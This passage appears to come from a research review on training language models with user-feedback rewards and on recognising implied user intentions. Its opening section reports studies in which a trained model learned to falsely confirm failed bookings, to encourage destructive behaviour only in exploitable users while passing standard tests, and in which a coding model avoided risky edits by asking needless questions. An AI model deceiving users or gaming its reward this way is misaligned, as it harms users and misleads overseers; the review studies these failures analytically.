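In simulations, the same incentive has led to deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the tool for booking tickets returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users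 out of booking.

The harm can also be limited to a few users. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage destructive behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of the total, and it continued to treat the others appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings aren't realistic for most users, but the 2% result suggests that a small minority may be enough to teach a model this behaviour.

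FACA guards against false booking confirmations by checking the database, but this works only if some conversations in the group succeed. The outcome then counts against the one with the false confirmation. If all of them fail, only the users' reactions count, and a user who believes the false confirmation will confirm or close the conversation, which earns +1. All conversations failed in 28% of groups for the smaller agent and 20% for the larger. In all 18 Telecom tasks that only the outcome-only agent solved, the user ended the FACA agent's conversation before the problem was fixed. This shows that users in these tests can stop too early, but it isn't evidence of deception, because the outcome-only agent had 25 such endings in the tasks that only FACA solved.

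How strongly people reward flattery seems to depend on who is judging and in what setting. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more validating reply to the less validating one in three preference datasets. The margin was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own messages, and −2.3 points in a dataset that recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. People talking to a chatbot about their own lives may therefore be among the least reliable judges of when it should disagree with them.

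Some reactions are harder to win with flattery. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less likely. But the model couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

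By contrast, both of the models Meta trained to earn heart emojis ended replies with a question about half as often as the original model, because users tended to give hearts when a conversation was over. Neither reward depended on whether the user's request was missing anything.

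## Recognising an intention without acting on it

A message can contain every fact a model needs and still be easy to answer badly. Someone who tells a chatbot about their first birdhouse may just want the achievement noticed, not a list of improvements. The message is then an indirect request, like "Can you pass the salt?"

A model may fail to detect what the user wants, or it may detect it and give its usual reply anyway. The second failure should be easier to fix with a reward, because training only has to strengthen the link between information the model already has and a reply it already sometimes produces.

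### Identical endings, different intentions

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, compared pairs of messages that end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One message opens with "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", and the other with "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". The first user wants recognition and the second wants an evaluation. The test used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intention.

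Kwon trained probes on the models' internal activations just before the reply began, and tested them on wordings they had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe distinguished the two intentions 74% of the time at the sixth layer and 100% at the 24th. Probes reached 100% in all six models tested, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. A classifier that used only the words of the messages scored 48%, about the same as chance, whereas in the study of incomplete requests by Kamiński and colleagues, such a classifier had done about as well as the probes.

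The probe might have detected only the presence of an instruction, because the users who wanted an evaluation gave one and the others didn't. Kwon therefore wrote versions in which both users gave an instruction, for example by asking the model to celebrate with them. Probes still scored between 90% and 100% in four models, compared with 69% from the words alone. They scored 99% in two models that had not had any instruction training, so this information seems to come from learning to predict text.

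In a harder version, the user never states the wish. Describing a birdhouse as a birthday present for the user's mother suggests a wish for appreciation, while saying it will go into a portfolio suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes scored between 87% and 95% across the six models, compared with 65% when using the words alone. Messages about presents are also warmer in tone, so Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, with chance at 50%. At least in Llama, the probe may therefore rely partly on tone or other features of the context.

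### Feedback that the user didn't want

A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Kwon therefore also measured how often the models, in their ordinary replies, avoided offering feedback to users who wanted recognition.

| Model | Replies without unwanted feedback | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 45–68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 47–72% |
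| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 53–77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 72–92% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 80–95% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 87–98% |

Three of the models thus often failed to act on an intention that a probe could identify perfectly. Strengthening the internal direction that separates the two intentions raised their scores to between 85% and 98%, but it could also override an explicit request for criticism.

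Replies were classified as offering feedback or not using a list of typical phrases. To check this method, Kwon and two independent raters judged 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them. The two independent raters agreed well (kappa = 0.70), and the phrase list matched the majority judgement for 88% of the replies.

However, the failures are milder than they may sound. One reply called the project exciting and offered to help with any feedback. Another offered to read the user's short story and comment on it. The messages contain the words "here it is" but not the object itself, so offering to look at it is a fairly natural response. The experiment shows models offering unwanted feedback more than criticising people's work. Kwon also acknowledges that a kind reader may sometimes be right to offer a gentle suggestion.

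The gap between information and behaviour was smaller in the birthday present case, where the user only implied what they wanted, because a present already invites a warm reply. The gap was clearer for a second kind of implied intention, whether users wanted to be heard or wanted help with a problem. Probes told these two groups apart between 71% and 86% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B had the most accurate probe, but its replies to the two groups differed little. It offered solutions to 42% of users who wanted help and 32% of those who wanted support.

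These results come from a single author and mostly concern one contrast, between recognition and evaluation. Most of the messages were templates, but 23 that Kwon wrote by hand gave similar results. All the models were open, because probing requires access to their activations, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. That model avoided unwanted feedback 78% of the time, so size alone doesn't explain which models have the problem.

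### What a reward could change

Prompting gives some indication of what training could achieve. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the user wanted, the share of replies without unwanted feedback rose from 65% to 93%, so the model can evidently give the right reply. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to help.

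Kwon didn't train any model with a reward, but the conditions look favourable for GRPO, which needs both good and bad replies in the same group. If every reply to a message had a 65% chance of being right, all eight replies in a group would get the same reward only about 3% of the time ($0.65^8 + 0.35^8 \approx 0.03$). In practice, the model probably gives the same kind of reply to some messages every time, so more than 3% of groups would provide no training signal.

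The matched messages could serve as training data, as complete and incomplete problems do in ICPO. The model would receive a reward of 1 for acknowledging what the first user said and for offering criticism to the second. Training would need both kinds of message, because a model trained only on the first kind could earn the full reward by never criticising anything, and would become less useful to anyone who wanted an honest opinion.

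### Low scores on a broader test

The case that models recognise intentions but fail to act on them is weaker if they misunderstand most intentions. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) tested 20 models on questions drawn from 49 existing datasets. In each question, the model reads a message, conversation or piece of writing and identifies the intention behind it from up to ten options. The material includes banking enquiries, propaganda and scientists' reasons for citing a paper.

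The full test has 12,909 questions, and a "Gem Set" contains 470 difficult ones. The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when a question has several correct answers.

| Model | Full test | Gem Set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.2 | 3.8 |
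| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 4.1 |

The other 13 models scored between 27.1 and 51.0 on the full test. The proprietary models answered three samples of 470 questions instead of the whole set. Nobody appears to have published scores for models released since May 2026.

The paper emphasises that 17 of the 20 models did worse on the Gem Set than random guessing, which would score 15.2. For the 11 open models, this follows from the researchers keeping only questions that every open model had failed on a first attempt. This selection probably also favours questions whose official answer is wrong or debatable, which would lower the proprietary models' scores too.

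The estimate of human performance, 81.1, is also uncertain. Yin and colleagues derived it from figures in the original datasets, often agreement between annotators, rather than from people taking the test. Many of the datasets reported no such figure.

One possible reason for the scores below 60 on the full test is that the models don't know how each dataset's creators divided up intentions. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the benchmark's training data, which raised its score from 38.1 to 70.5. They then repeated the training, leaving out one subject area each time and testing the model on that area.

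| Subject area | Before training | Trained on the other areas | Trained on all areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily life | 50.3 | 55.1 | 87.7 |
| Empathetic response | 18.5 | 19.4 | 68.8 |
| Teaching | 20.4 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| General questions | 53.6 | 77.8 | 86.9 |

Training improved scores by about 26 points in areas it included and by 6 in areas it didn't, averaged over all 12 areas. Most of the gain seems to come from learning the categories of particular datasets, although Yin and colleagues describe the result as strong generalisation between areas. A model can recognise that someone is upset and still choose a different label from the one the annotators chose.

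IntentGrasp therefore doesn't contradict Kwon. A probe has to separate two sharply different wishes, whereas the benchmark requires a model to choose the right description from a long list. The benchmark also measures only models' answers, so it can't show whether they had information they failed to use.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* measures how much a model's answers vary with what users want and how much they vary with phrasing, without relying on fixed categories. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger models' answers generally depended more on what users wanted, but the improvement with size was uneven and often modest. Together, these studies suggest that some models have trouble acting on simple, clear intentions, and that finer distinctions may still be hard to recognise at all.

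### Rewriting the request instead of changing the reward

If a model responds well to explicit instructions, a developer could supply those instructions without training the model further. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation so far as one explicit request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers.

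The mediator follows a short list of rules. To produce them, the researchers took five problems from each task and had a language model compare a failed conversation with the complete instruction for the same problem. One rule is to collect every number and relationship the user has supplied and ignore the assistant's replies.

They tested the method on four tasks from the sharded conversations of Laban and colleagues, with the pieces in a more natural order.

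| Assistant | Complete request | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, with mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper's four task scores for GPT-5.2 with complete requests average 91.1, not 92.7.)

The mediator added 20 to 24 points and recovered more than half of each model's loss. The assistants also became more consistent between runs. With GPT-4o-mini, summarising the conversation gave only 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts from earlier messages, gave 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the assistants had trouble with understanding what users intended rather than with remembering what users had said.

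Much of the gain has a simpler explanation. A mediator that ignores the assistant's replies also removes any wrong answers among them, which several studies have identified as a major cause of failure. Laban and colleagues had already found that models do nearly as well when given all the pieces of a request in one list as when given the original request. A useful further comparison would give the assistant only the user's messages, without rewriting or earlier replies.

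The researchers also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because vague messages don't contain the missing information. If a user never mentions how many people are coming to dinner, neither a larger model nor the mediator can supply the number, and somebody still has to ask. The argument holds early in a conversation, but by the last turn of this test the user has supplied it all.

The mediator has practical advantages over a new reward. It works with proprietary models that outsiders can't train, and it needed only 20 example problems. Its gains are also larger than the ten points that RLAAR brought Qwen3-8B on a similar test, though the models and set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison. However, the mediator requires an additional model call and can introduce errors of its own. If it misinterprets the user, the assistant receives a clear request for the wrong thing,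 without the original words that would have revealed the mistake.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by training the mediator with a reward. Nobody has yet tested a mediator on messages like the one about the birdhouse. Kwon's experiment with prompts suggests that a mediator could help if its output made the wish for recognition explicit, but might do harm if it only implied the wish.

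### Whether people prefer replies to the implied meaning

Acting on an implied intention is worthwhile only if users like the result. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages in which the user was implicitly seeking information, seeking guidance or expressing a feeling. Five language models answered each message with and without a note stating which of the three applied.

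In the main experiment, 84 people rated individual replies for relevance and quality on a scale of 1 to 5. Replies written with the note scored higher on both. For messages that expressed a feeling, the gain was about a third of a point on each measure. For messages seeking guidance, it was 0.25 for relevance and 0.40 for quality. The gains for messages seeking information were smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because models already treat most messages as requests for information.

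Another 29 people then compared pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the note 67.6% of the time. The researchers used only ten pairs, drawn from cases where ratings in the earlier experiment had differed by more than two points, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often people would prefer such replies in general.

The researchers told the models what each user intended, so the results show only that people like replies to an intention the model has been given. A model that has to guess the intention will sometimes be wrong, and the experiments don't measure how much users would dislike that.

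Even people often disagree about the intention. When 51 participants sorted the 30 messages into the three groups, 72% chose the most popular group for a typical message, but only 43% did for one message. A reward based on the most popular choice would count the other 57% of participants' readings of that message as errors. GPT-4o matched the most popular choice for 26 messages.

### When to follow the literal words

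Hota and Jokinen warn that a system that reads between the lines may infer more than users meant to disclose, or seem presumptuous and manipulative. How confident should a model be before it acts on a guess instead of the words? Suppose that the guess is right with probability $q$. Following the words when the guess was right costs the user $a$, and following the guess when the user meant the words costs $b$. Acting on the guess is better if

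$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If someone writes "Can you book a table for Friday?", asking for the details does almost no harm even if they only wanted to know whether the assistant can make bookings. With $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, a probability above 10% that they want a booking is enough to justify asking. If someone writes "Fix the spelling in this letter" and the model suspects that they would also like a better style, rewriting the letter could do far more harm than leaving the style alone. With $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, the model should be more than 90% sure before rewriting it. It can also correct the spelling and offer to improve the style, which lets the user decide.

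The user's explicit statements should also change $q$. A user who asks for blunt criticism has largely ruled out the guess that they want only praise, just as a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words.

The right threshold also depends on who is speaking. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had models build structures from coloured blocks for two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural guess is to copy the missing detail from the previous structure, so "two blocks" next to a blue tower would mean two blue blocks. This guess was always right for Pia but right in only four of twelve such cases for Lisa, whose words were reliable only when taken literally.

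A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $20p - 10$ points on average, whereas asking first earns 5, so a model should ask when $p is below 75%. So it should guess with Pia, and ask Lisa once it has learned what she is like. The last column below follows from the reported accuracy and number of questions over 40 instructions.

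| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Approximate points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

A perfect builder that knew both speakers from the start would earn 340 points. GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked a question, while Gemini asked both speakers about almost every gap. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because of its unnecessary questions.

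In a separate version of the task, the models rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, and Gemini was 0.28 points less confident. Both could detect the difference between the speakers, but neither used it to decide when to ask. Kwon found a similar gap in less capable models, using their activations. Claude's confidence differed by only 0.1 points, so it may not have detected the difference.

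Rewarding models for acting on implied intentions could easily make over-reading worse if every training example contained a hidden meaning. *PASK* (2026) tested whether models detect needs that users haven't stated, and found that many were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), however, models that understood spoken requests better were generally also better at recognising when no reply was necessary. One exception, video-SALMONN 2+ 72B, stayed silent most of the time. It was right in 83.2% of the cases that called for silence, but its overall score was only 9.6. Training therefore needs examples in which users mean exactly what they say, and the reward should count an unwanted inference as an error.

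Scoring only the final result can also hide over-reading, because a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) separates successes in which the assistant fully drew out the user's hidden intention from those in which it didn't. A reward could use this distinction to give less credit for guesses. But it would also give less credit to an assistant that correctly understood a hint without asking, which is the behaviour a reward for implied meaning is supposed to encourage.
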